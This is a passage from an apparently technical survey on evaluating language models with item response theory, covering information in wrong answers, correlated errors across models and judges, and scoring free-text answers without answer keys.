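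In a more direct test, the researchers estimated ability from errors alone. They fitted the item parameters to four fifths of the language models and held them fixed. They then estimated each remaining language model's ability from its full responses, from its right-or-wrong scores, and from only the wrong options it had chosen. The rank correlation with the full-response estimates was 0.979 for the right-or-wrong scores and 0.943 for the wrong options.

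The wrong options contain a great deal of information about where a language model ranks, though less than the right-or-wrong scores do. The test used the adapted NRM's own estimate as the standard of comparison, so it shows that the errors agree with the rest of the responses, not that either measures knowledge.

The benefit of extra information should be clearest on short tests. Fei and colleagues used the fitted parameters to choose the most informative items, then ranked new language models on those items alone. With 41 items, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of 0.85 with the ranking from all 31,554, which means that about 92 percent of pairs of models were in the same order in both. The adapted NRM did better than the other methods when there were few items.

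Many of those pairs were easy to order, since the group contains both tiny models from 2019 and large ones from 2026. Evaluators usually want to separate the best few models, and general benchmarks have few items that help with that. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, fitted a four-parameter model to 12 language models and 41,871 items. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the strongest language models had abilities well above 3.0. These estimates are rough because they come from only 12 language models, but a gap that large suggests that most items provide little information about the leading models.

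### What the answer key contributed

All 14 benchmarks have answer keys, and the adapted NRM uses them in the difficulty b, so someone without a key could not fit it as it stands. The easiest solution would be to drop the fallback pattern, because the remaining model needs the key only to decide which end of the scale is high. Fei and colleagues tested this version for another purpose, as one of their three removals. It correctly predicted whether an answer was right or wrong 83.8 percent of the time, compared with 84.0 percent for the full version, and which option a model chose 70.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.7 percent. Very little of the improvement in prediction therefore depends on the key. They give no Arena correlation for this version, so we don't know whether its ranking would be equally good.

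The estimate from wrong options depends more heavily on the key, because an evaluator needs it to set the right answers aside. Selecting only wrong answers also reveals something about ability, since missing an easy item is a sign of low ability whichever wrong option the language model chose. To measure what the choice of wrong option adds, we would have to divide that option's probability by the total probability of a wrong answer. Option B of the worked item barely changed the weights before this division. After it, equal prior weights become 0.23, 0.34 and 0.43 for abilities −1, 0 and 1, so among respondents who miss the item, choosing B is a sign of high ability. Fei and colleagues don't describe making this adjustment, so some of the 0.943 may come from which items each language model missed.

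The two plain NRMs are the best evidence about scoring without labels because neither uses the key during the fit, though the researchers included them only for comparison. The one fitted to first choices reached a correlation of 0.831 with Arena, compared with 0.866 for accuracy based on all the labels. In this data set, then, using the key only to set the direction of the scale seems to lower the correlation slightly. The comparison would be worth repeating with the version that has sharpness and position terms but no fallback pattern, using a few anchor items to set the direction. Fei and colleagues already have the data for this, and could also check that version's highest-slope options against the hidden labels.

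Such a test should also keep related language models on the same side of the split. The 189 language models in this study include 64 families with public weights, and a random split will often put members of one family on both sides. In the MMLU records, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* found that language models with similar average probabilities formed separate bands on a plot of estimated ability. Models derived from Mistral made up most of one band. Related models may also share errors, which the NRM can wrongly count as a sign of ability. Holding out whole families, or all language models released after a certain date, would show whether the item parameters work for unfamiliar language models.

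### Do people and language models choose the same wrong options?

An evaluator might get around the shortage of respondents by estimating the slopes from human tests, many of which already have thousands of test-takers, and then applying them to language models. This would work only if a wrong option meant the same thing in both groups.

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared 18 language models with people on 1,053 multiple-choice items in reading, history and economics. They gave each model every item four times, with each option appearing once in each position, and averaged the first-token probabilities. Because the models' probabilities were far more concentrated on one option than people's answers were, they also adjusted how concentrated each model's probabilities were to match the human answers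 as closely as possible.

The baseline was a predictor that gives the correct option the same fixed probability on every item and divides the rest equally among the wrong options, regardless of which ones attract people. Only a few very large language models clearly beat it, and only on the easiest set of reading items. Even this was a best case, because the adjustment had used the same human answers as the comparison. Smaller language models did no better, although they make more mistakes. The language models were much more similar to one another than to people in how likely they were to answer each item correctly.

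Language models and students make some of the same mistakes. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) compared them on 3,202 four-option items. The probabilities that the larger language models gave to the wrong options correlated with how often students chose them, with coefficients of 0.28 to 0.37. When a language model answered wrongly, it picked the students' most common wrong option about 49 to 59 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from choosing evenly among the three wrong options.

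Language models that imitate students can predict how hard an item is, but they often miss the wrong option that real students choose most. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play students of different abilities on 631 mathematics items from the National Assessment of Educational Progress. The share of simulated students who got an item right predicted its real difficulty well, with correlations of up to 0.82 when the researchers combined several models. But simulated and real students had the same most popular wrong option on only 31 to 47 percent of items. Acquaye and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 25 percent for four-option items. Those items have only three wrong options, so the chance level should be 33 percent, and the weakest results are no better than that.

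Training a language model on human answers may help more. Ormerod and Kim (2026), in *Multimodal Item Parameter Estimation using Simulated Response Probabilities*, trained one to reproduce how often students at each of 20 ability levels chose each option, using data from 13.88 million responses to mathematics items. On new items, the difficulties they derived from its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. Difficulty depends on the curve for the correct answer, so this result doesn't show that the slopes of the wrong options are equally accurate. And a language model trained this way predicts students' errors rather than the errors it would make when trying to answer correctly.

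An evaluator therefore can't assume that slopes from a human test apply to AI systems. For example, option H on item 14 of the physics test has a high slope because of which students chose it. A language model that chose H would receive the same credit as a student, even if the language models that usually choose H are weak.

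## What happens when models choose the same wrong answer?

Language models make mistakes that are more like each other's than like people's. Shared error occurs when several respondents give the same wrong answer more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

Shared errors violate local independence. Suppose five models have equal ability and two of them are near-copies of each other. If one of the five gives the near-copies' unusual wrong answer to item 1, it is probably a near-copy, so we can also guess its answer to item 2. Its answers are therefore still related after we fix ability, and a fitted NRM would represent this dependence as differences in θ.

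Models that share wrong answers do limited damage when there is an answer key. A model with 8 right answers out of 20 still has 8, however many others agree with it. The shared answers do distort the item parameters, because the fit counts the same response pattern several times, and they make the standard errors too small. Without a key, agreement is the main evidence about which answers are correct, so the shared answers also influence which answers are treated as correct.

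### Ten models and twenty items

Suppose ten models answer 20 items with four options each. Six are near-copies that choose the same option on every item and are wrong on 12. The other four are independent and are right on 16 items each. No two of these four miss the same item, and they never choose the same wrong answer as the near-copies.

| Items | Six near-copies | Four independent models | Majority vote |
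|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | All right | All right | Right |
| 5–8 | All right | Three right, one wrong | Right |
| 9–20 | All wrong, with the same option | Three right, one wrong with a different option | Wrong |

The majority vote is right on 8 items, half as many as any of the independent models.

Weighting each model's vote by how often it agrees with the others makes the problem worse. On average, a near-copy matches the other nine models on 71 percent of items, while an independent model matches them on 43 percent. Cultural consensus theory, which estimates competence from these matches, gives each near-copy a competence of about 1.00 and each independent model 0.17. Scored against the answer key, their competences are 0.20 for the near-copies and 0.73 for the independent models.

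The entropy rule leads to the same mistake. Under this rule, the end of the ranking with less scattered choices is the able end. A tenth of ten models is one model, so we compare all six near-copies with all four independent models. The near-copies' choices have zero entropy on every item. The independent models split three to one on 16 items, which gives an average entropy of 0.65 bits, so the near-copies are classed as the able group.

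Assuming that respondents beat chance doesn't identify the true key either. The ten models would average 74 percent correct if the near-copies' answers were the key, compared with 56 percent under the true key.

The answers would look the same if the near-copies had been right on all 20 items. In that case, three of the four other models would have shared a wrong answer on each of items 9 to 20. One of the two groups must be sharing errors, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

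### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. On the public leaderboard HELM, where 71 models had answered 14,042 MMLU questions, pairs of models agreed on 60 percent of the questions that both missed. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed on 33 percent. On a public Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and up to ten options per question, pairs agreed on 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random picks.

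Having the same developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face data and 2 on HELM, and having the same base architecture raised it by about 8 on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM. Kim and colleagues' regression for HELM predicts 52 percent agreement for two models from different companies if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, and 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate.

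Models with no announced connection can also be near-copies. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the HELM questions they both missed.

Newer models show the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed. When models failed an item, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The paper doesn't explain how this average was calculated, and the figure would be too high if it included items that only one model missed.

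A majority vote of the 15 models scored 0.843, compared with 0.905 for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. For 98.4 percent of the items, at least one model was right. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was well above their average of 0.746, and an evaluator without an answer key wouldn't know which model was best, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting doesn't help is too strong. Some of the failures came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest items were about a government resolution that the models had not been shown, and one had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

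Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses the loss as a number of votes. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The gold label for each of the 1,000 items was the majority answer of 100 people. If k judges' errors have equal variance and an average correlation of φ, the variance of their mean error is [1 + (k − 1)φ]/k times that of one judge. Independent judges would achieve the same variance with a panel of size

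n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the equivalent number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8 percent. In a simulation where each judge kept its own error rates but erred independently, the vote was right on about 94 percent. All nine judges agreed on 319 items, and 9.1 percent of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli calculates that this share would have been about 0.02 percent if the judges' errors had been independent.

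Part of the correlation comes from difficulty, since judges that err independently still tend to fail on the same hard items. Kohli allowed for this by grouping items by how much human annotators disagreed, and found that difficulty measured this way explained only 7 percent of the shortfall. But human disagreement may poorly predict which items are hard for language models, so difficulty could explain more.

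### Shared error or an ordinary wrong option?

An attractive wrong option can make independent models agree. On the worked item with options A to D, most of the able respondents who miss it choose B. The table shows how often two respondents of equal ability would choose the same wrong option if both missed the item and their choices were independent.

| Ability of both respondents | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 | θ = 3 |
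|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement when both are wrong | 34% | 42% | 57% | 83% |

Agreement rises with ability, much as Kim and colleagues found, even though these respondents share only θ. The NRM uses this kind of pattern to get information from wrong answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate models may tend to choose wrong answers that are closer to correct.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, tested how much of the shared error remains after allowing for differences between questions and options. They reanalysed data from the same two leaderboards, treating each option as a separate right-or-wrong item. A model was marked correct on a wrong option if it didn't choose it, so a tempting wrong option counted as a difficult item. When they gave every option its own difficulty, the correlations between models' errors became much smaller, and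 some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

This doesn't prove that the models err independently, because a fitted model can explain mistakes that all the respondents share by treating those items as very hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by training 40 random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees) to predict people's incomes. The forests were very similar, but their errors looked unrelated when the researchers analysed the forests alone. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other kinds of classifier, which showed which cases were hard for all the classifiers and which were hard only for forests.

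The HELM models may be too alike for such a test to work. Among the more varied Hugging Face models, the researchers found two clusters that matched developer and model family better than strengths in particular subjects, which they take as evidence of some real shared error. They also prove that a flexible enough statistical model can explain any pattern of agreement without shared error, so the evaluator has to decide in advance which causes of agreement count as ordinary.

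Exam boards have a similar problem when two students' answers match suspiciously often. The ω index uses the NRM to calculate how many matches to expect without copying. For each item, it takes the probability that a student of the suspect's ability would choose the option the other student chose. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches. *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (Romero, Riascos and Jara, 2014) traces the index to Wollack's 1997 work.

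For example, one student answers 30 copies of the worked item, choosing A 16 times, B 10 times, C three times and D once. A second student with θ = 0 should match about 9.2 of these answers, with a standard deviation of 2.5. Matching 20 would be more than four standard deviations above that. In simulations based on 12 Colombian school exams, Romero and colleagues found that a version of ω detected the most copying among the indices that kept false accusations at the intended rate.

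The calculation doesn't need an answer key, because reversing the ability scale leaves the NRM's probabilities unchanged. An evaluator could apply it to language models, but would have to estimate the option curves from models unrelated to the suspected pair, because related models' answers would affect the baseline used to judge the pair.

To distinguish a shared error from an ordinary distractor, an evaluator would need the options chosen by many models of different origins and a wide range of ability. The evaluator would also need gold labels for some items and a record of which models share a developer, base model or training data. If two related models agree more often than unrelated models of the same ability, they share something besides ability. If origin makes no difference and stronger models choose the wrong option less often and the gold answer more often, the option is an ordinary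 distractor. If the strongest models of every origin tend to choose the wrong option, the evaluator can detect the mistake only with the gold labels.

### Errors that contradictions prove

Some shared errors can be proved without labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one.

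A false agreement occurs when two models both accept the false claim of a pair. Each model can do this in two ways. It can accept both claims, which we call A, or it can flip the pair by accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, which we call F. The rate of false agreement is therefore

P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂)

where the subscripts refer to the two models. We can observe the first term without knowing which claims are true, because it is the proportion of pairs on which both models accept both claims. The other terms can't be negative, so the first term is a lower bound on the rate of false agreement.

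Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10 pairs, both also accept the true claim. The false agreement rate is 10 percent, and the contradictions prove that it is at least 6 percent.

The remaining four errors look just like correct answers. If two models both accept a claim and reject its opposite, they are either both right or both wrong, and we observe the same responses either way. Gorbett and colleagues show that the lower bound cannot be raised without assumptions about which claims are true. If the six near-copies in the earlier example consistently accepted their chosen option and rejected the others, the lower bound would be zero, even though all six are wrong on 12 of the 20 items.

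Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters on four sets of paired claims. The contradictions accounted for 71 to 98 percent of the false agreements, depending on the data set, but many of the models said "yes" too often. Correcting for this lowered the range to 30 to 78 percent. On three of the four data sets, 8 to 37 percent of the claims both models in a typical pair accepted were false, and the contradictions could prove only 2 to 11 percent false.

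The method detects fewer false agreements when models are more consistent. The researchers also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read a model's verdict from its internal activations instead of its output. The probes were trained on both claims of each pair, so they rarely contradicted themselves. They were more accurate than the outputs, but on the same three data sets, contradictions revealed only 5 to 39 percent of their false agreements. The guarantee also depends on writing the pairs correctly, because two models can rightly accept both claims if both are true.

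### When the reference labels share the error

When there is no answer key, evaluators sometimes use a strong language model's answers instead. Kim and colleagues tried this and found that it overrated models weaker than the one supplying the answers, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones.

Suppose a judge is right on 80 percent of items and a weaker model on 60 percent, and the weaker model misses everything the judge misses. Then both are right on 60 percent of items and both wrong on 20 percent. If they choose the same wrong option on 60 percent of the items they both miss, the judge marks another 12 percent of the weaker model's answers as correct, and the weaker model's measured accuracy is 72 percent instead of 60.

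Human labels can share errors with the judges too. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how correlated these errors are. The method needs scores from at least two judges and at least two sets of reference scores for the same answers, but neither reference set has to be free of the judges' errors.

The method assumes that a judge's score is the answer's true quality, plus an error common to all the judges, plus an error of its own. Each reference score has the same form, except that it may contain more or less of the common error. Let T be the variance of true quality, S the variance of the common error, and β₁ and β₂ the covariances of the two reference sets with that error. The observable covariances are then

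- J = T + S, between two judges
- M₁ = T + β₁ and M₂ = T + β₂, between the judges and each reference set
- R = T + β₁β₂/S, between the two reference sets

Subtracting T from each shows that (J − T)(R − T) and (M₁ − T)(M₂ − T) both equal β₁β₂. When we set them equal, the T² terms cancel and

T = (JR − M₁M₂) / (J + R − M₁ − M₂)

If J = 1.8, M₁ = 1.2, M₂ = 1.4 and R = 1.1, then T = 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. This gives S = 0.8, β₁ = 0.2 and β₂ = 0.4, so both reference sets contain some of the judges' shared error. The formula is undefined when a reference set contains as much of that error as a judge does, because the denominator is then zero.

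The method's weak point is its assumption that all judges respond equally to quality and to the common error. If that were true, every pair of judges would have the same covariance, which Sunkavalli uses as a preliminary test. Both real panels he examined failed it. One was made up of three people who had rated 431 stories, and the other of six language models from different providers that had graded 499 answers to mathematics and science questions. The language models' sensitivity to whether an answer was correct ranged from 0.32 to 0.87, but the method requires it to be 1 for all of them.

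Sunkavalli applied the estimator to the six language models anyway, using artificial reference sets built to have correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7 with the common error. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. Rescaling each judge by its true sensitivity brought them to 0.02, 0.27 and 0.56, but this required knowing which answers were correct. Judges also often give whole-number ratings, and if all the judges and reference sets use such ratings, the overlap isn't identifiable, however many reference sets there are.

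### Remedies

Anchor items are the most direct remedy, because they bring in evidence that doesn't depend on agreement. In the ten-model example, an NRM would place the near-copies at one end of the scale and the independent models at the other. An anchor from items 9 to 20 supports the right direction. An anchor from items 1 to 4 doesn't favour either direction, since all ten models agree there. An anchor from items 5 to 8 supports the wrong direction, because the only model that missed it was independent. If we drew five of the 20 items at random as anchors, they would favour the right direction 82 percent of the time, the wrong direction 6 percent, and neither 11 percent. Even with the right direction, θ would mostly show which group a model belongs to.

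If we keep only one of the six copies in this example, each of items 9 to 20 gets three correct votes and two different wrong ones, so the vote is right on all 20 items. With real models, it is harder to tell which ones to remove. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's effective number of independent votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Removing two judges without changing the average correlation would have left about 2.1. Each of the three most correlated pairs contained judges from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Colombian law questions, models also clustered by accuracy rather than by developer.

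Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their probes' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of probe. False agreement barely changed, at 9.8 percent within families and 8.9 percent across them, and with another kind of probe it was slightly higher across families. Two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and an error correlation of ρ share errors at the rate

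p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each err on 20 percent of false claims, lowering their error correlation ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims they both get wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. But if the second model comes from another family and errs 25 percent of the time, that share is 9.5 percent, which removes most of the benefit. Using a more diverse pair is worthwhile only if it doesn't reduce accuracy much. Checking for unusual agreement between particular models is therefore more useful than relying on company names.

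The third option is to include the dependence in the statistical model. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, do this for yes-or-no votes. Given the true label y, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(Σ_j h_j v_j + Σ_{j<k} w_jk v_j v_k)

where v_j is 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. The term h_j describes how readily judge j votes yes, and w_jk describes how strongly judges j and k tend to vote yes together. Both can depend on y. If all the w_jk are zero, the judges are independent. A large positive w_jk allows the model to attribute two judges' agreement to their similarity, so it can count six near-copies as little more than one vote.

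Ignoring the dependence can keep the error rate above zero even with an unlimited number of judges. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case in which every judge is better than chance, but the whole group sometimes settles on the wrong label together. A method that assumes independence counts this agreement as overwhelming evidence. With a method that uses the true dependence, the strength of the agreement helps identify the label, and the error rate falls to zero as the panel grows. On three real tasks with six language models as judges, their method did better than the standard ones.

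An evaluator still has to estimate the dependence between models, and ten models have 45 pairs, while 100 have 4,950. In Kohli's tests, weights based on the correlations between judges' errors closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one data set but did worse than a plain majority vote on another, even though he calculated them from gold labels. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates without labels but assumes that judges err independently, scored 70.7 percent on the main data set, below the majority vote's 72.0.

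## Can free-text answers be scored with these models?

Free text lacks the fixed answer categories that the NRM and the partial credit model need. Methods for combining crowd workers' labels need them too. *Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2016) points out that these methods rely on the probability of each possible answer given each possible truth, which nobody can estimate for every pair of texts. It suggests either breaking the task into yes-or-no questions or grouping similar answers and treating the largest group as the consensus. *Quality Control in Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2024), a survey, notes that many open questions have several acceptable answers, so two workers can disagree without either being wrong.

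### Grouping answers by meaning

An evaluator can group equivalent answers without knowing which are correct, then treat each group as an option in a nominal response model. This works best when most respondents give one of a few recurring answers.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *Crowdsourcing Control*, had crowd workers type answers to 134 math questions about as hard as those on the SAT. For one question, 14 workers had to find the largest odd factor of 860. Six gave the correct answer, 215, and five gave 43, which is the largest prime factor. The other three answered 3, 5 and 55.

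With many more respondents, an NRM could estimate a useful slope for 43. But the slope for an answer that only one respondent gave would be as unreliable as that of any rarely chosen option. The model also can't score a new answer, such as 20, because it has no slope for it. The fitted probabilities of the existing groups already sum to one, so the model gives 20 a probability of zero.

An analyst could put all the rare answers into one "other" group, but this treats them as equally good evidence of ability. On a hard question, that group might contain careless guesses and a correct answer that only one strong model found. Using broader groups from the start would leave fewer rare answers, but might merge a valid proof with one that fails at a single step.

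In Lin and colleagues' model, a worker who gets the question wrong either repeats an earlier wrong answer or gives a new one. After N wrong answers, the next wrong answer repeats a particular one that f workers gave with probability f/(N + h), and is new with probability h/(N + h). The constant h was 1 in the experiments.

Of the first seven answers to the question about 860, four were 43, two were 215 and one was 5. If 215 is correct, the other five answers are wrong. Under the model, the next wrong answer is then 43 with probability 4/6, 5 with probability 1/6 and something new with probability 1/6. Because wrong answers are likely to repeat, repetition counts for less in the model than independent agreement would.

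A majority vote of the first seven workers would have chosen 43. Lin and colleagues' system also used the workers' records on earlier questions, where the first three who answered 43 had done poorly. It kept requesting answers and chose 215 after receiving 14. It made one error over all 134 questions, while majority voting made six at a similar cost.

The method fails when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. If all workers have the same probability p of being right, the first wrong answer to appear is, on average, more likely to recur than the correct answer when (1 − p)/(1 + h) is greater than p. With h = 1, this happens when p is below one third. In simulations of such questions, collecting more answers made the system more confident in the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues also left open how to recognise the same answer when it is written in different forms, such as different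 units.

### Letting a judge assign levels

Instead of grouping answers, an evaluator can have a judge, usually a language model, mark them against a rubric (a list of criteria or levels). *BLUEX v2* (2026) does this for 880 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. For example, an answer about muscle contraction that meets two of three criteria scores 6.67 out of 10. The number of criteria met gives ordered levels from 0 to 3, so we could fit a partial credit model to these marks.

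Once a judge has marked the free-text answers, the judge's marks serve as the missing labels. Among respondents who answered the same questions, the partial credit model gives the same ranking as the judge's total marks. The model adds standard errors and can compare respondents who answered different questions, but it can't correct the judge's mistakes. A generalized partial credit or graded response model can give some questions more weight, but it estimates those weights from the same marks.

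In *BLUEX v2*, the language model Sabiá-4 wrote the scoring criteria, judged the answers and was one of the 21 models evaluated. The paper acknowledges that this may be circular. If Sabiá-4 has a misconception, it may write it into the criteria and then give its own answers credit for matching it.

With several judges, an evaluator can compare their scores. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) estimates how measurable each criterion is from how often all the judges agree on it, then uses item response theory to choose informative criteria. According to the paper, agreement between only two judges provides no independent signal for calibrating a criterion. Even with more judges, a criterion can pass because they all misread it in the same way.

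### Is a consistent judge an accurate one?

In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) fitted a graded response model to the ratings of seven language-model judges. The rated texts and images take the place of respondents, so θ stands for their quality instead of a respondent's ability. Four versions of the judge's instructions take the place of items. One is the original, and the others contain typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms.

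Each version has its own slope and thresholds. Choi and colleagues rejected the nominal response model because ratings are ordered, and the partial credit model because it would give all four versions the same slope. The generalized partial credit model would have let the slopes differ.

They computed two measures without human ratings. The first takes the variance of estimated quality among texts with the same rating and compares it across the four versions. They accept a judge if the standard deviation of this variance is less than 10 percent of its mean. The second is reliability:

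reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance)

The study used 0.7 as the threshold for acceptable reliability. GPT-4o passed both tests when rating the relevance of summaries, with values of 0.05 and 0.92. No judge passed on every criterion, and all seven had reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether a conversational reply was understandable. In a follow-up on the conversation task, more detailed instructions generally made the ratings less sensitive to wording.

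Choi and colleagues also compared the judges with people. On images, the judges' reliabilities were between 0.80 and 0.96, yet their ratings barely correlated with human ratings. On text, the correlations were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5. A judge can therefore be consistent while measuring something other than what people mean by quality. If a judge overrates long summaries under all four versions of the instructions, the model's estimate of θ will partly reflect length.

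In September 2026, Zhu's *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* showed that such a figure may reveal little about the judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten elements it might contain. Because Zhu chose which elements to include, the gold labels had no annotation errors. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged which elements were present, and 180 answers had usable verdicts.

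Zhu computed KR-20, a standard measure of how consistently the elements of a checklist rank the answers. When the elements have similar variances, KR-20 is approximately Kr / [1 + (K − 1)r], where K is the number of elements and r is the average correlation between them. With K = 10 and r = 0.098, this gives 0.52. The exact values were 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the gold labels, so a scorer that made no mistakes would have looked about as reliable as the judge.

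The two values are so close partly by coincidence. If the judge had made errors at the same rates but independently, the coefficient would have fallen to about 0.47. Its errors instead clustered within questions and answers, which raised the coefficient again. In simulations with the judge's overall error rate fixed at 4.72 percent, changing only how much the answers differed in quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

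The reliability formula Choi and colleagues used has the same weakness. Suppose a judge's error variance is 0.2. If the variance of estimated quality is 0.8, the reliability is 0.8. If the same judge rates more similar texts, with a variance of 0.2, the reliability falls to 0.5. Choi and colleagues interpret low reliability as a fundamental limitation of the judge, but Zhu points out that reliability also depends on the texts.

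Checking the judge against the gold labels showed that it was much too lenient, which KR-20 could not show. The judge accepted 10.4 percent of missing elements but rejected only 0.1 percent of those present. Zhu recommends reporting these two error rates, and also computing any reliability coefficient on the gold labels for comparison.

### Errors that collect in the middle

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) used gold labels. Its respondents were 17 language models that graded students' answers from two science datasets, SciEntsBank and Beetle. Experts had labelled each answer as correct, partially correct or incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, or outside the subject. A model's grade counted as right if it matched the expert label.

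The statistical model is a Rasch model with an added term, u. The log-odds that a language model grades an answer correctly are θ − b + u, where θ is its grading ability, b is how hard the answer is to grade, and u allows the language model to be better or worse on a particular question. Estimates of θ from two separate halves of the answers correlated at more than 0.99, and estimates of b from two halves of the language models correlated at about 0.79.

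Language models with similar overall scores differed in how quickly their accuracy fell as answers got harder. On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, Gemma-3-12B graded 16.6 percent of answers correctly and Llama-3.1-8B graded 2.1 percent correctly. Random guessing among the five labels would be right 20 percent of the time. Accuracy is low here partly because an answer counts as hard when these same language models misgrade it.

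As answers became harder to grade, the language models increasingly labelled correct, contradictory and irrelevant ones as partially correct. They also often labelled partially correct answers as correct. If a partial credit model used these grades as its levels, many answers would get middle marks only because they were hard to grade.

Cong and colleagues recorded only whether each grade was right. Because the five labels are the same for every answer, an NRM could also take into account which wrong label a grader chose. However, 17 graders would be far too few to estimate a separate set of slopes for each answer.

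### Shared criteria as a common scale

Judges can often compare two texts more precisely than they can assign either one an absolute level. But scores from comparisons within one question are not on the same scale as scores from another question. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for search results.

A language-model judge first compares the documents found for each query, which gives each document a score x within that query. The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about every document, ranging from whether its topic is related to the query to whether it treats the topic in depth. A two-parameter model treats documents as respondents and these criteria as items. A document's position on the common scale is

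θ = τx + α

where τ and α are constants for each query. The criteria have the same difficulty and discrimination for every query, so their answers determine τ and α.

For example, the best document for each of two queries might have x = 1. If τ = 1 and α = −1 for the first query, its document has θ = 0. If τ = 2 and α = 0.5 for the second, its document has θ = 2.5. The criterion of directly answering the query has a fitted difficulty of 0.71 and a discrimination of 1.16, so the first document has a 0.31 probability of meeting it and the second has a 0.89 probability.

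Schmidt and colleagues tested the scale against 7,080 grades from 46 people who could not see the scores. Calibration raised the rank correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. The calibrated scores ranked a useful document above one that wasn't useful 91.0 percent of the time, compared with 65.1 percent for the benchmarks' existing labels.

This is good evidence that shared criteria can make judgements comparable across questions. They can't correct the order within a question, because τ is always positive and the formula preserves the order of x. None of the five criteria covers whether a document's claims are true. That may be acceptable for search relevance, but an evaluator of scientific answers would need criteria about correctness and a judge able to apply them.

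### Robertson's additive model

A judge may be able to tell whether two texts concern the same source even when it can't tell which is better. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, give a language model pairs of responses, such as summaries. In a real pair, both responses are about the same source document. In a shuffled pair, they are about different ones. The score is

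(share of real pairs recognised) + (share of shuffled pairs recognised) − 1

If the judge correctly labels 80 percent of the real pairs and 90 percent of the shuffled ones, the score is 0.7. A judge that calls every pair real scores zero.

The score should fall when a response omits or distorts material from its source, because the response is then harder to match with others. Rewording a response can't add information about the source. However, a system could raise its score by adding source details, useful or not, and Robertson and Koyejo did not test deliberate attempts to do this.

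Robertson (2025), in *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation*, turns these scores into abilities. Each response comes from an agent, which here means a language model with particular instructions. Some agents do the task faithfully, while others change the style, distort the content or make little effort. Robertson averages an agent's score on an item over its pairings with all the other agents, then fits

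s = θ − b

where s is the average score, θ is the agent's ability and b is the item's difficulty. Robertson's paper describes the pairs as coming from the same or different agents, but its data come from the earlier study, where the judge's question was about the source.

The additive model has no logistic curve, so the gap between two agents should be the same on every item. If they score 0.5 and 0.2 on one item, they might score 0.3 and 0.0 on a harder one. In the three domains Robertson studied, the median departure from equal gaps was between 0.08 and 0.15. Converting the scores to log-odds made the departures several times larger. Robertson takes this as a reason to avoid the logistic curve, but part of the increase comes from the change of units, since log-odds stretch every difference at least twofold. The additive model predicted unseen scores for medical summaries only slightly better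 than a logistic Rasch model, with typical errors of 0.121 and 0.123.

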